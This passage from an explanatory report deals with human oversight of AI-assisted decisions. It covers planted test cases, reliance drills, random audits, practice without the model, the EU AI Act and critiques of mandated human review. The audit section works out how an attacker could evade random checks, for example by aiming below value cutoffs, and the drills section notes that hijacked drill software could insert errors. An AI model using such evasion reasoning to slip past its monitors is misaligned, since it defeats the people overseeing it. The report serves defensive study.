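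Evidence on explanations is mixed, and in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists the ranking of the formats depended heavily on the method of analysis. The radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. But in cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, they were right 95.8 per cent of the time with a ranked list of diagnoses and 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. After adjustment for decision time and text length, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points compared with no AI, while the ranked list lowered it by 4.8.

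In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a plausible reason for such mixed results. In their experiments with mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer to a hard task easier to check. Marks on a scan are more likely than written arguments to make an answer easier to check.

### Planted test cases

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and many remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Telling searchers which parts of a picture they had not looked at did not help, and neither did splitting the picture in two. Making people wait before they could answer did not remove the effect. Having two people search gave contradictory results.

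Planting extra targets worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 32 students to search for two rare letters among similar ones. In one block of trials, the researchers added 50 planted cases to 150 real ones and, after each planted case, told the students where the letter was. The students found 75.6 per cent of the real targets in that block, compared with 68.0 per cent without planted cases, and did not raise more false alarms.

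In an earlier experiment, all the planted cases for some students contained the same letter, and those students got better at finding that letter but not the other one they were looking for. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students did not search more of the picture, but looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. A bank that plants only crude forgeries should therefore not expect its staff to get better at spotting subtle ones, and an attacker has good reason to use a kind that the bank has not thought of.

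Another of the experiments suggested that planted cases help because they make targets seem more common, and not because of the feedback alone. If so, planting only a few a year will achieve little. A bank where one application in 1,000 is fraudulent would have to add about 19 planted cases per 1,000 to make the rate seem like one in 50. Analysts would have only about 2 per cent more cases to review, but nobody has shown that one in 50 is enough, and the students in the experiments, who searched for letters, may behave differently from fraud analysts.

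Airports have used planted cases for years. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. Many countries require it, and screeners who fall below a set standard may have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Screeners might learn to recognise the editing instead of the weapon. Hospitals that use planted cases must also make sure that nobody treats a patient for a planted tumour.

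### Drills with wrong advice

A reliance drill tests whether people reject bad advice, whereas planted cases test whether they find a target. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly insert mistakes into a model's output and see whether staff notice. Before the drill, the organisation decides what kind of mistake to use and assesses the risk. Afterwards, it checks for accidental harm and helps staff who failed, starting with a simple warning.

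In Hunter and colleagues' main example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. As a drill, about one draft in 1,000 contains a deliberate medical error, and the software blocks the email if the doctor tries to send it. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, the researchers would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also warn that drills may make staff anxious, or so suspicious that they reject good advice.

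The hospital would learn little about any one doctor from drills at that rate. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would face about 12 drills a year. If she missed three, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. The hospital could get a much better estimate for the whole staff by pooling the results of 100 doctors. It would also need to compare these results with unaided work, as in the experiments with doctors, before it could blame missed errors on over-reliance.

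Hunter and colleagues only sketch a trial, with about 150 medical students, so the benefit of drills has not yet been measured. They compare drills to phishing simulations, in which companies send their own employees fake scam emails. But Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and reported in 2022 that the training shown to people who fell for a simulation did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more vulnerable. Drills may therefore be more useful for measuring over-reliance than for reducing it.

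Drills that insert errors into medical advice also add to the attack surface. An attacker who gained control of the drill software could use it to insert convincing errors, and staff who spot a real manipulation may dismiss it as another drill. A hospital should protect the software as carefully as the model and treat every reported error as real until somebody has checked.

### Random independent audits

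Reviewers who are asked to check everything can get tired and check superficially. In four small workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases. Focusing on those cases makes sense for accidental errors but can miss an attack that makes the system give a wrong answer with high confidence.

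An attacker cannot predict which cases an auditor will re-examine if they are chosen at random. If an independent auditor re-examines 5 per cent of cases and recognises 80 per cent of the manipulations among them, the chance of finding a given altered case is 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 per cent. If the attacker alters 50 cases, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent.

| Share of cases audited | One altered case | Campaign of 10 | Campaign of 50 |
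|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 34% | 87% |
| 20% | 16% | 83% | More than 99.9% |
| 100% | 80% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A random audit of 5 per cent of cases takes little work and protects against an attacker who repeats a trick, but one who needs only a single success escapes 96 per cent of the time. Transfers of 10 million dollars or readings at a dam, where one falsified case could do serious harm, therefore need checking every time, before anyone acts on them. This need not add much work if such cases are few. Out of 10,000 cases, the 5 per cent audit covers 500. Including all of the 100 most valuable cases adds about 95 checks and raises the chance of catching one altered case among those 100 from 4 to 80 per cent. Attackers may then aim just below the cutoff, so the audit rate should rise gradually with the value at stake.

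The 87 per cent figure assumes that the auditor has an independent chance of recognising each manipulation. If there is instead a 20 per cent chance that the attacker's method deceives the auditor every time, the chance of discovering the campaign falls to 74 per cent. Auditors should therefore examine the original evidence before seeing the model's answer, and if possible obtain that evidence from a source the attacker could not reach.

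*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2024) notes that outside auditors may go easy on a client because they want to be hired again. It suggests rotating auditors, though each new one then has to learn the system.

### Practice without the model

An organisation can test its fallback by switching the model off during an exercise. The exercise should last long enough for a queue to build up and should include the decision to switch off, since staff may disagree about who has the authority to make it. The organisation can count errors and completed cases to estimate how a real outage would affect accuracy and output.

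Occasional exercises may not preserve skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI only through practice, which they lose now that AI does the work. This is an argument, not a measured result, but it supports requiring each person to do a minimum amount of work without AI.

Nobody knows how much unaided practice people need to maintain their skills. Endoscopists in a Polish study still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47 per cent) without AI after it was introduced, but their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, doing nearly half of the examinations unaided was not enough to prevent it. Feedback on what people missed may matter as much as the amount of practice.

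Unaided work also puts patients at risk, because clinicians miss as many findings in a session without the model as they would during an outage of the same length. Radiologists can avoid many of these misses by reading each image themselves before consulting the model. In colonoscopy, this would require a second pass with the camera, so recorded examinations with known results may be a better way to practise.

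### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these measures legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them and staying aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.

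These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and critical infrastructure, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products such as medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Regulators will presume that a provider who follows them has complied with the Act.

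Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the high-risk rules take effect on fixed dates, even if the standards are late. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A bank that buys a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these protections. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity and systems that detect financial fraud, although both are obvious targets.

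*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause automation bias. A duty to make people aware of the bias is also hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much, since studies have found that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

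### Can a required human check do harm?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that requiring a human check can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, but most of the evidence he reviewed suggested otherwise. London police officers, for example, judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. People also override algorithms, often wrongly.

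Green's second objection is that if human oversight does not work, requiring it gives a false sense of security and lets governments adopt systems that they would otherwise have to improve or reject. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green replies that if the score was too unreliable to use alone, there was little evidence that a judge's oversight made it safe. Human oversight also shifts blame from the managers who chose the system to the employee who failed to correct it.

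In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term for advertising a human role without showing that it has any effect. European data protection law encourages this, because some of its safeguards apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can try to avoid those safeguards by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval.

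Laux accepts much of this but does not think human overseers can be judged as a group, because their reliability depends on their role, expertise and incentives. He argues that each arrangement needs its own test, and that testing is easier for safety, where everyone wants fewer deaths, than for fairness, where people disagree about what a good result is. Green himself mentions an American child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

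The multidisciplinary paper *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical reply. It divides oversight into layers, in which some people check individual outputs, others watch for patterns over weeks and others enforce the rules. Someone who sees 500 approvals together may notice a campaign that no reviewer could spot from one file. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, and they share Green's concern that a badly designed check creates an illusion of control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) also considers human involvement worthwhile only if it improves something.

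These replies weaken Green's claim that people cannot do the job, but not his demand for evidence. Evidence matters even more for security than for the honest errors he had in mind, because an attacker can choose the cases that reviewers handle worst. The law may not require such evidence. Laux, writing about a draft of the AI Act, thought that interpreting the draft to require tests of whether human oversight works would go too far. A hospital that wants to know how often its doctors accept wrong advice may have to find out on its own initiative.
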